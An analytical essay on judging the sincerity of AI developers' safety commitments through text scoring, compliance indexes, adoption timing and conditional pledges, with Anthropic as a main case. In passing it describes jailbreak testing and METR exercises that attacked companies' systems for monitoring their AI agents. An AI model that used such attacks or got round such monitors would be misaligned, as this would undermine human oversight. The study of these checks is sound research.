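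| Outside review | 2.2 | Will ask outside experts for input on its assessments | No | None | Auditor |
| | 3.0 | Will have at least one outside party review the risk report and ask it to publish its findings | Yes | Model is "highly capable" and the public report is significantly redacted | Any reader, once Anthropic says the condition is met |
| Compliance | 2.2 | Will commission an outside check of its procedures about once a year | Yes | None | Auditor |
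| | 3.0 | Same promise | Yes | None | Auditor |

Three of the five clauses in version 2.2 are non-specific, so its cheap-talk index is 0.6. Only one is non-specific in version 3.0, so the index falls to 0.2. By this measure, Anthropic's promises became much clearer.

But the only clause that became vaguer is the promise to pause. The index gives it the same weight as the clause on the timing of a report, although keeping it could burden Anthropic more than the other four clauses together. The promise now depends on what Anthropic believes about its rivals, and even an auditor with every internal document might be unable to tell whether the evidence of a lead was "clear".

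The change is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic had already said that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Still, version 2.2 made pausing the rule and allowed an exception based on a rival's conduct. Anthropic's reason for the change, that a lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace, does not affect the coding.

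Small decisions also affect the result. The 5–10 per cent figure for security staff and the interval of 6–12 months are both forecasts. A program that looked only for numbers would count them as specific, and version 2.2 would then score 0.2, the same as version 3.0. Choosing different clauses would also change the scores. Matching also misses promises that were dropped. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to delete a model's weights if it couldn't protect them adequately even with temporary measures. Version 3.0 has no corresponding promise, so the comparison leaves this one out.

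A serious study would have two people independently code every clause and would report how often they agreed. It would also show results for the most demanding promises separately instead of averaging them with the rest. Even then, it would describe only the February 2026 version of the policy, which Anthropic has since revised several times.

### Precise promises that fail and vague ones that hold

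Specific wording makes a broken promise easier to detect, but it doesn't make a company more likely to keep the promise. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing the model's tests, although the company had committed to sharing evaluation results. Google DeepMind's framework no longer names its three councils, but they may still meet as often as before. Someone comparing only the texts would credit xAI for the promise and fault Google DeepMind for the deletion.

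A document can also state a goal precisely without committing to it. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". A goal with a date and a number would score well with ClimateBERT, regardless of what Anthropic wrote about it elsewhere.

The problem gets worse once companies know how researchers score them. Suppose a developer has made ten vague promises and ten specific ones, for an index of 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. If it adds twenty specific promises that are trivial to keep, such as publishing a safety newsletter on the first Monday of each month, the index falls to 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 even though all ten vague promises remain. Bingler and colleagues cite research showing that companies adjust their wording when they expect algorithms to analyze it.

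This also limits what we can infer from the climate results. The companies in the 2024 study wrote their reports between 2010 and 2020, mostly or entirely before they could have known about the index. The researchers planned to make ClimateBERT public, and any link between vague language and emissions in those years might disappear once companies write their reports with it in mind.

Developers can raise their framework scores just as easily by changing only the text. Stelling and colleagues published suggestions for raising each of the 780 scores, which sincere and insincere developers can use equally well. Either kind of developer could reach 54 per cent by copying its competitors' best passages. Researchers could make such edits less rewarding by giving more weight to promises that are harder to keep, but they would have to judge that difficulty from outside the company.

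### Comparing AI claims with patents

Recent work on "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI, relies less on wording alone by comparing it with other data. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, studied companies listed in mainland China from 2015 to 2024. They measured how much each company wrote about AI, used its AI patents and industry to estimate how much it would be expected to write, and treated the excess as a sign of AI washing.

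Companies with more of this excess were later more likely to receive government subsidies for innovation and more likely to break regulations. This makes innocent enthusiasm a less convincing explanation for the excess, though a company can use AI heavily without patenting anything.

Lenders seem to have become more sceptical after China's government made AI a national priority in its 2021 five-year plan. Borrowing costs for companies with a habit of AI washing rose by at least 0.125 percentage points relative to other companies. The average cost in the sample was 1.69 per cent. The AI-washing companies mostly lost an earlier advantage, and didn't end up paying more than the others.

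These companies exaggerated what their technology could do, whereas an insincere AI developer exaggerates how careful it is. To adapt the method, a researcher would need a measure to replace patents, such as spending on safeguards or the number of days outside testers had with each model. With so few developers, comparing each claim directly with the matching record would be more informative than a statistical estimate, even if the comparison covered only a handful of claims.

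## Measuring AI developers' conduct against their claims

Researchers can check a climate pledge against the amount of greenhouse gas a company emits. Burning a litre of diesel releases about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so anyone who knows how much fuel a company bought can estimate the resulting emissions. Large American power stations also measure emissions in their chimneys and send the readings to the government. Scientists convert other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, so a researcher can compare a dairy company's methane with an airline's exhaust. Companies still report many of these figures themselves, and estimates of their suppliers' emissions can be poor. But nearly every company has emissions to measure each year, and the wording of a pledge doesn't affect how much carbon dioxide a litre of diesel releases.

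An outcome measure is a figure for what a policy is supposed to change, which researchers can get without relying on the policy's text. Tonnes of emissions are one example, but AI safety has no comparable measure.

One reason is that the disasters are rare. Suppose a careless developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a careful one has a 0.1 per cent chance. After ten years, the careless developer has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with 99 per cent for the careful one. We therefore learn almost nothing from a decade without a disaster, even though one developer is ten times as dangerous as the other.

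Developers also keep some safeguards secret, sometimes for good reason, since describing how a filter recognizes questions about weapons would help people evade it. An outsider who finds nothing published about a safeguard can't tell whether it doesn't exist or is secret. Developers who publish test results choose their own tests and thresholds, so a model that passes at one company might fail at another. There is also no agreement on how much extra protection against biological weapons would make up for weaker protection against theft, so anyone who calculates an overall safety score has to assume an answer, often by counting every item equally.

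### Scoring the White House commitments of 2023

Researchers have mostly relied on what companies can document. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight commitments that predate the 2026 accord. The Biden administration obtained them from 15 companies in 2023, and Apple joined the following year.

The commitments don't specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company stores the weights securely, whether it has a programme to detect threats from insiders, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company scored 1 if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence, and 0 if they didn't. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations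 of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13. The first companies to sign generally scored higher than later ones. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the other ten companies.

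| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% | Companies that make no such models passed automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 report their models' capabilities; five report safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Two showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All belong to a government consortium; two share non-public information with government |
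| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | 35% | Two cover every risk named in the commitment |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | None showed that it helps citizens understand the technology |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

(The last row has two values because Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the companies with no points for weight security but give it full marks in their table.)

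The score for marking AI content is less inflated than it seems, because the eight companies that make image or audio models still averaged 84 per cent, more than for any other commitment. Many of them follow a shared technical standard, and six help run the organization behind it, so they had a clear idea of what to do.

Scores for weight security are harder to interpret, because a company may protect its weights well and prefer not to describe how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but note that at least one company documented each of the three practices. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws. People won't report flaws for a reward they haven't heard of, so a company that hasn't published one almost certainly doesn't have a useful one.

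The scoring was also generous in places, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organizations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

Expert judges can consider such contradictions. For the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preventing a catastrophe that threatens humanity), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 from public material and a survey of the companies. Each expert gave each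 developer a letter grade in each domain and decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

| Developer | Score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- | Yes |
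| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

The institute's most serious charge is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. Reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anyone can check how the wording changed by comparing the old and new frameworks. But a weakened pledge doesn't show that a company has passed a danger point without pausing. Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework because the reviewers were judging the whole document.

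The grades also partly reflect things the companies didn't do themselves. Z.ai has no published framework, and the institute attributes the company's rating largely to Chinese regulation.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A strict panel might give everyone low grades without changing the order, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades. But Mistral disputes its ranking, and told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls. The complaint is fair for some indicators, though customers who can add controls can usually remove them too.

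### When companies supply the evidence

The five developers that answered the survey hold the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or answering may raise a company's grade by giving the experts more evidence to credit. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the published grades. Openness also counts directly toward the grade, since ten of the 37 indicators are about information sharing.

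A yes-or-no rubric that credits only documented practices can rank a company above one that carries out far more of its promises. Suppose three companies each promise 30 practices. The first carries out 20 and publishes evidence of all 20, so it scores 67 per cent. The second carries out the same 20 but documents only ten, so it scores 33 per cent. The third carries out just 12 but documents them all, so it scores 40 per cent and ranks above the second.

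Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis when scoring companies. They considered this fairer because companies then control their own scores, but it makes the measure circular for our purposes. Comparing a developer's framework with its score largely means comparing some of its publications with others. The two may agree because the company keeps its promises or because the same department wrote both.

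Counting known failures has the opposite bias. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap it had previously missed in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. A researcher who counted known lapses would hold that gap against Anthropic but record nothing against a developer that never looked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found Anthropic's report moderately reassuring overall, provided the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst. Readers can't confirm from the report itself that it meets this condition, however candid it is.

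### Figures that outsiders could collect

The number of days from a model's release to its safety report is the easiest figure to collect, because both dates are public. But California's transparency law requires developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, so this measure mostly identifies companies that break the law. It also ranks a thin report published on time above a thorough one published a week late. Counting from the day most employees get the model would be more useful, because the model can affect the company's work from then on. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes that date as one of the most useful in METR's recent study of Anthropic, but outsiders don't normally have it.

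No single tester's records are enough to calculate the share of releases that outsiders tested. From January to early November 2026, METR listed six evaluations or reviews of Anthropic's models, systems or reports, two of OpenAI's and none of Google DeepMind's, though Google DeepMind uses other testers. The depth of the work also varies widely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent more than eleven weeks on one study of Anthropic. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from an internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it requested no redactions. A useful record would include how many days of work the testers did, what they could see, and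 whether the developer could stop them from publishing.

Security audits could fill the gap that Wang and colleagues found on model weights, but the fact that a company was audited is weak evidence, and the findings are usually confidential. Counting the flaws that auditors find wouldn't help much either, because a developer that hired better attackers or gave them more access would probably look worse. The time a company takes to fix a known flaw is a better measure, provided the person who found it confirms the repair. In 2026, METR published the results of two exercises similar to security audits, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR hasn't verified this.

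Resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid, comes closest to an outcome measure. Outsiders can test released models, and failures are common enough to count. To distinguish a model that fails 50 per cent of the time from one that fails 40 per cent, a tester needs about 390 independent attempts on each. Testers should give attackers the same budget for every model and keep their questions private so that developers can't train models on them. They should also check whether the answers would help a real attacker, because a weak model that answers everything may be harmless.

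Even a good jailbreak test measures how well a developer's safeguards work, not whether its commitment to safety is sincere. Repeating old attacks would reveal more about effort, because if a published attack still works on a developer's models six months later, ignorance no longer explains the failure.

California law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. The definition is narrow and mostly covers events in which someone is killed or hurt, so most companies should have nothing to report in most years. A company with poor monitoring will also discover, and therefore report, fewer incidents. The public sees only anonymized summaries, which can't be used to compare developers, but state officials could check whether a developer's public account of an incident matches the one it filed.

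Safety staffing and computing power would be good evidence of a company's priorities, although they measure what it puts in rather than what it achieves. Staff numbers depend on job titles, which makes them easier to inflate than computing power. But computing power can also be hard to classify, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests could count as either safety work or product development. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public therefore still lacks this figure from the developer with the best grade for information sharing, though the dropped check isn't evidence that the share spent on safety was low.

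### Checking a claim against internal data

An evaluator who can see a company's records can pick one claim and look for the data behind it, so they don't need a measure that works for every developer.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI models automating research. Anthropic had concluded, based partly on a staff survey, that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low. METR found that the survey was too small and too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because better evidence had appeared since the model's release. Someone who checked only the conclusion would have missed the poor argument for it.

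Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI development. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarizes this threshold as AI plausibly causing progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. It therefore matters a great deal whether the speed-up is above or below twofold.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested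 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public report therefore understated the acceleration, though Anthropic's sentence matched its best estimate. The report omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold and how easily that estimate could be wrong. This is a mild form of selective disclosure, but it is weak evidence of bad faith because Anthropic gave METR the version that exposed the omission and METR was able to publish the comparison.

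METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a broader study published on the same day as its review of the August report. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. This result can't prove the August statement false, because the study describes October and the risk report covered the period up to July. The two may also use different baselines, since Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with its own earlier pace.

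The study does show why internal data matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump and no lasting change in pace, but that this is much harder to argue once unreleased models are included. In METR's main analysis, scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

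The public can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but an insincere company would give the same reason. Giving METR access was a costly signal, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement about whether Anthropic's claims are accurate.

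There are some grounds for trusting METR's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticized companies' redactions, which gives even an honest evaluator a reason to be gentle.

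## Whether early adopters are more sincere than late ones

Few outsiders can inspect a developer's records as METR did, but anyone can look up when a company first published a safety framework. Sociologists have a theory that organizations that adopt a practice before anyone expects it probably want its effects, while those that adopt it after everyone else may only want to look normal.

### Civil service reform in American cities

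Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker developed this two-stage account in 1983 by studying how American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Under the older patronage system, politicians gave city jobs to their own supporters and dismissed their rivals' supporters. Civil service rules tied hiring to qualifications and examinations, and barred politicians from firing people for political reasons.

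Tolbert and Zucker inferred cities' motives from which ones adopted civil service rules. *Civil Service Adoption in America* (Anzia and Trounstine, 2024) recounts that early adopters tended to be larger and to have a bigger middle class. A large city had more to administer and so more to gain from competent staff. After about 1915, a city's characteristics no longer predicted its decision well. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that later cities adopted the rules because people had come to expect them of any proper city.

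That conclusion doesn't quite follow. Once the neediest cities have adopted a reform, the remaining ones are more alike, so their characteristics will predict less even if they also act on need. The late adopters may also have had a motive that nobody measured. Anzia and Trounstine found a plausible one in data on more than 1,000 municipal governments. Cities where firefighters had organized early were significantly more likely to adopt civil service in the first decades of the twentieth century. The firefighters wanted protection from dismissal, and in 1932 they dropped leaflets all over Salem, Oregon, to campaign for it. The two-stage account would attribute a reform that late to conformity, but the firefighters cared a great deal about its effects.

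Tolbert and Zucker also studied why cities adopted the rules, not whether politicians then obeyed them. A city could copy the reform to look respectable and still follow it. To learn whether late adopters behave differently from early ones, we need studies that measured compliance after adoption.

### Late adopters that changed less

In their 1994 study of executives' incentive plans, Westphal and Zajac could see whether companies used the plans they adopted. Early adopters were more likely to use them to align the chief executive's interests with shareholders'. Later adopters were more likely to leave them unused, which suggests they wanted the approval that came with having a plan.

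A study of American electric utilities is closer to the case of AI. In 1995 the Department of Energy and the utilities' representatives set up the Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The industry hoped to head off legislation, and a utility that joined and did nothing faced no penalty. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) covers the programme until 2000. Utilities that joined early cut their emissions significantly more than those that never joined, but late joiners did no better than non-participants. There was no significant effect across all participants, so an analysis that ignored joining dates would have missed the early joiners' cuts.

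The two-stage account is wrong about the early joiners' motives. They faced more political pressure in their states than late joiners did, depended more on regulators, and were more visible. Delmas and Montes-Sancho point out that a utility interested only in the practical benefits could have made the same improvements without joining. An early joining date can therefore predict better conduct even if the company joined under pressure.

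The early joiners had also invested more in environmental improvements before they signed, so some of them may have promised to do what they were already doing. Such a promise is honest, but adoption is substantive only if the policy changes something, and we can't learn whether it did by comparing joining dates.

### The order in which AI developers published

The table lists the twelve developers that METR counted in March 2025, when most of the frameworks were new. The third column shows how many of METR's nine common elements each framework contained. The fourth shows whether the developer set conditions for halting a model's development, its release, or both.

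| First published | Developer | Elements out of nine | Conditions for halting | Future of Life Institute framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic | 9 | Both | B- |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI | 9 | Both | C+ |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 9 | Both | C |
| Later in 2024 | Magic | 7 | Development | Not graded |
| | Naver | 5 | Release | Not graded |
| Early 2025 | Meta | 8 | Both | C- |
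| | G42 | 9 | Both | Not graded |
| | Microsoft | 9 | Both | Not graded |
| | Amazon | 8 | Release | Not graded |
| | xAI (draft) | 5 | Neither | D |
| | Cohere | 3 | Neither | Not graded |
| | Nvidia | 3 | Neither | Not graded |

Seven of the twelve companies with frameworks published them around February 2025, the deadline in the Seoul commitments. Adoption then stopped, and METR listed the same twelve companies in December. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six Seoul signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM and Samsung had published narrower documents. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish full frameworks. The new texts it noted that year came from companies that already had a framework.

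This sequence looks much like the one in American cities. The three earliest adopters were building some of the most capable models in the world, so they had the most use for rules about dangerous models. The companies that published at the deadline were more varied, and included a chipmaker and a supplier of business software. Cohere's framework, for example, concentrates on risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. Magic fits the pattern less well because it was a small start-up that published well before the deadline.

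The grades also seem to support the theory. The institute graded five of these developers, and the earlier a developer first published, the higher its grade. If dates had nothing to do with grades, this exact order would occur one time in 120. Stelling and colleagues also gave their two highest scores to the first two adopters.

But these scores mostly measure documents, and early adopters had advantages in writing them. METR took its nine elements from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three policies were bound to include all nine. Early adopters also had more time to revise. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy up to May 2025, and Stelling and colleagues scored the fourth. A fair comparison would use each company's first version, or the version it had a set time after first adopting a policy.

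Late adopters also had an advantage, because by early 2025 any company could read several published frameworks and borrow their best parts. G42 and Microsoft published at the deadline, and their frameworks had all nine elements. A thin framework from that period is therefore better evidence of low effort than one from 2023 would have been, at least if the company builds models that could be dangerous.

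The Seoul pledge provides a fairer standard than METR's nine elements. In announcing it, the UK government wrote that companies had committed, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't sufficiently mitigate. All three of the earliest frameworks had conditions for halting both development and release, compared with three of the nine later ones. That is a large difference, but even if adoption date were irrelevant, there would be a one in eleven chance that the three earliest were all among the six frameworks with such conditions.

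The result also depends on where we separate early adopters from late ones. Google DeepMind published its framework on May 17, 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. It may have been acting on its own initiative or preparing for the summit. If we move it to the later group, only two early adopters remain.

A framework can fall short of the pledge in other ways. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported just after the deadline that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promises.

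### The July and September signatories

The White House commitments of 2023 offer a comparison based on what companies documented doing. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September, and Apple the following July. Wang and colleagues found that the July group averaged 69 per cent on their 30 indicators and the September group 45 per cent, while Apple scored 13. (The individual scores listed in the paper imply about 43 per cent for the September group, which makes little difference.)

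Companies that signed two months after their rivals are hardly late adopters. Both groups had more than 15 months to act and publish evidence before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap in scores. They suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the July signatories' businesses.

The text of the commitments supports them. The July commitments covered models more powerful than the best then available. The White House's examples of those existing models were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2, all from companies in the July group. For the September signatories, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best one. Some commitments still didn't suit the September signatories well. For instance, a company that builds few models of its own has little reason to document how it protects model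 weights.

The mismatch on weight security accounts for only about 4 of the 24 percentage points between the groups. The July signatories earned eight of their 21 possible points on it, and by the paper's account the September signatories earned none. Other commitments may also have fitted the September group badly, but someone would have to check each indicator to find out how much this matters.

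Company size explains less than it first appears to. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could all afford large safety and policy departments, but so could Apple, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce, none of which scored above 53 per cent. Anthropic, a much smaller company at the time, scored 80 per cent. The number of people a company employs to work on the safety of its own models and to write about it probably matters more.

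July signatories may have scored higher because most of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. Six of the seven are members, while no September signatory is. The association has published technical reports partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so its members may score well because they share advice. Inflection is the only July signatory outside the association, and so the only company that could separate the effect of early signing from that of membership. It scored 37 per cent, below the September average, which gives no support to early signing as the explanation. However, Inflection is a poor test case because Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024.

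A better test would include only companies that train their own large models, and compare what each had in place before signing with what it had a year later. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether they changed anything. These reports would supply much of the missing data.

### When the law requires a framework

In New York, Massachusetts and Ohio, state law required at least some cities to adopt civil service rules, so we can't infer from adoption that those cities needed the rules or wanted to look respectable.

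AI developers are now in a similar position. California's S.B. 53 has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026. xAI dated its revised framework December 30, 2025, a date better explained by the legal deadline than by anything particular to xAI. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 impose similar duties from 2027. In Europe, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework. The lack of a public framework is therefore harder to interpret too, since a company without one, such as Mistral, may have given one to regulators.

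A company that published its framework before these laws took effect may still have been responding to legal pressure. Edelman studied personnel practices in 52 organizations after the civil rights laws of the 1960s in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*. The civil rights laws made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and formal grievance procedures for non-union employees spread as a result. Companies may likewise have written safety frameworks because they expected legislation. California's governor had vetoed a much stricter bill, S.B. 1047, five months before the Seoul deadline, and legislators were likely to try again.

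The laws could also encourage companies to promise less, since California can now fine a developer for violating its own framework. What counts as a violation is still unclear, as Stelling and colleagues note, so even a sincere company may cut promises that a court could read too strictly. Weakening a framework after 2025 is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of bad faith than the same change would have been in 2024.

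We can still learn something from what companies do beyond their legal duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington policy institute's comparison of these laws, explains that legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from both the California and New York bills before they became law. Developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Their choice is therefore voluntary and public, which makes it unusually helpful for studying sincerity. Companies that Illinois covers will no longer have this choice, since S.B. 315 makes outside evaluation compulsory.

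### The first adopter's retreat

Anthropic published the first framework and was arguably the first to drop an explicit pledge to pause, in February 2026. If early adoption reliably indicated sincerity, we would expect Anthropic to have been among the last to drop one.

The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because only a company that has made a pledge can drop it. Cohere, xAI and Nvidia had no conditions for halting in METR's 2025 count, so they had no such pledge to drop. Ranking companies by the promises they have withdrawn would put these three above Anthropic.

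Anthropic's pledge had also been in force about twice as long. It lasted 29 months, while Meta removed its promise to "stop development" after about 14. A company that adopted early has had more time to change its mind and more models that might trigger the pledge. Two companies are too few to show that early adopters generally keep their pledges longer than late ones.

Even so, this episode weakens the case for treating an early adoption date as lasting evidence of sincerity. The date is evidence about the people who ran Anthropic in 2023 and the pressures they faced then, but it is much weaker evidence about the company now that it has grown enormously. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges, so the outcome was much the same for early and late adopters.

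### How much a dozen dates can show

Suppose researchers had a perfect test of whether a developer follows its framework and applied it to all twelve companies, counting three as early adopters. If all three passed, the difference between early and late adopters would be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if no more than two of the nine later adopters passed. If even one early adopter failed, the difference could be significant only if every later adopter failed too.

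Only a nearly perfect split between early and late adopters would count as statistical evidence. Even a perfect split wouldn't identify the cause, because the early adopters also had the most capable models, the most safety researchers and the most attention from governments. A researcher studying cities or utilities can compare early and late adopters of similar size, but no late adopter is equivalent to Anthropic or OpenAI.

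The adoption date can still be a reasonable starting point for judging a single company. Suppose we think that half of late adopters are sincere and, going by the studies of incentive plans and utilities, that three-quarters of early ones are. An early adopter then skips a test it had promised, and we judge that insincere companies do this four times as often as sincere ones. Our estimate that the company is sincere should fall from 75 per cent to about 43, which is lower than our initial estimate for a late adopter. These numbers are invented, but with any plausible ones, a single well-documented lapse can outweigh the advantage of having adopted early.

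## What happens when a conditional commitment falls due

The most demanding promises in a safety framework require nothing until a model becomes dangerous enough, so a developer's inaction before then can't count against it. While every model is below the threshold, these if-then commitments give outsiders no evidence of sincerity, because sincere and insincere developers both carry on as usual. If we think half the companies that made such a promise are sincere, and five years pass without a model reaching the threshold, we should still give each company a 50 per cent chance of being sincere.

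### Why an insincere developer signs

Suppose signing brings a company a benefit of 2, through easier sales and friendlier legislators. If a model reaches the threshold, keeping the promise will cost 100 in lost sales and extra safeguards. The company thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a model will reach it.

If the company cannot get out of the commitment, it expects to lose 0.1 × 100 = 10 by signing. That is more than the benefit of 2, so an insincere company declines. A sincere company signs because it values preventing the harm at more than 100. The signature would then meet Spence's condition and be good evidence of sincerity.

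Now suppose the company can revise the promise when it falls due, with a loss of 5 from bad publicity and reduced trust. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the insincere company signs too and expects a net gain of 1.5. The cost of keeping the promise no longer affects its decision, because it would still expect to lose only 0.5 if it promised something ten times as expensive. An ambitious promise is therefore no more convincing than a modest one if both are equally easy to revise.

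The insincere company would be deterred from signing only if it stood to lose more than 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 by revising. Deterrence is harder when the danger is remote. If the company thinks the chance of reaching the threshold is 0.01, it will sign even if it cannot revise, because it expects to lose only 1. OpenAI, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), recalls that it first published its framework "well before" its models approached such capabilities. Planning that early was sensible, but it was also when a promise carried the smallest expected loss.

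Few executives will have done this calculation. Some probably believed they would keep the promise and discovered how much they would have to give up only when a model came close to triggering it. Since 2025, several models have come close enough for us to see what developers do.

### Safeguards applied before a firm result

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stronger set of protections called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. Anthropic's policy required these protections if a model reached a threshold for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections and was applying them as a precaution.

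The measures were substantial. Classifiers screened prompts and answers for help with these weapons, and Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems, which made it hard to steal a file as large as a model before anyone noticed. The classifiers used extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions.

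It is less clear whether Anthropic applied the protections voluntarily. It described the decision as proactive, but its own rule already required them if it couldn't show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. By not declaring the threshold crossed, Anthropic also kept the option of removing the protections if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

Anthropic had also made the promise easier to keep. Eight days before the launch, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than theft. The argument is reasonable, but a company struggling to meet the standard would have wanted the same change.

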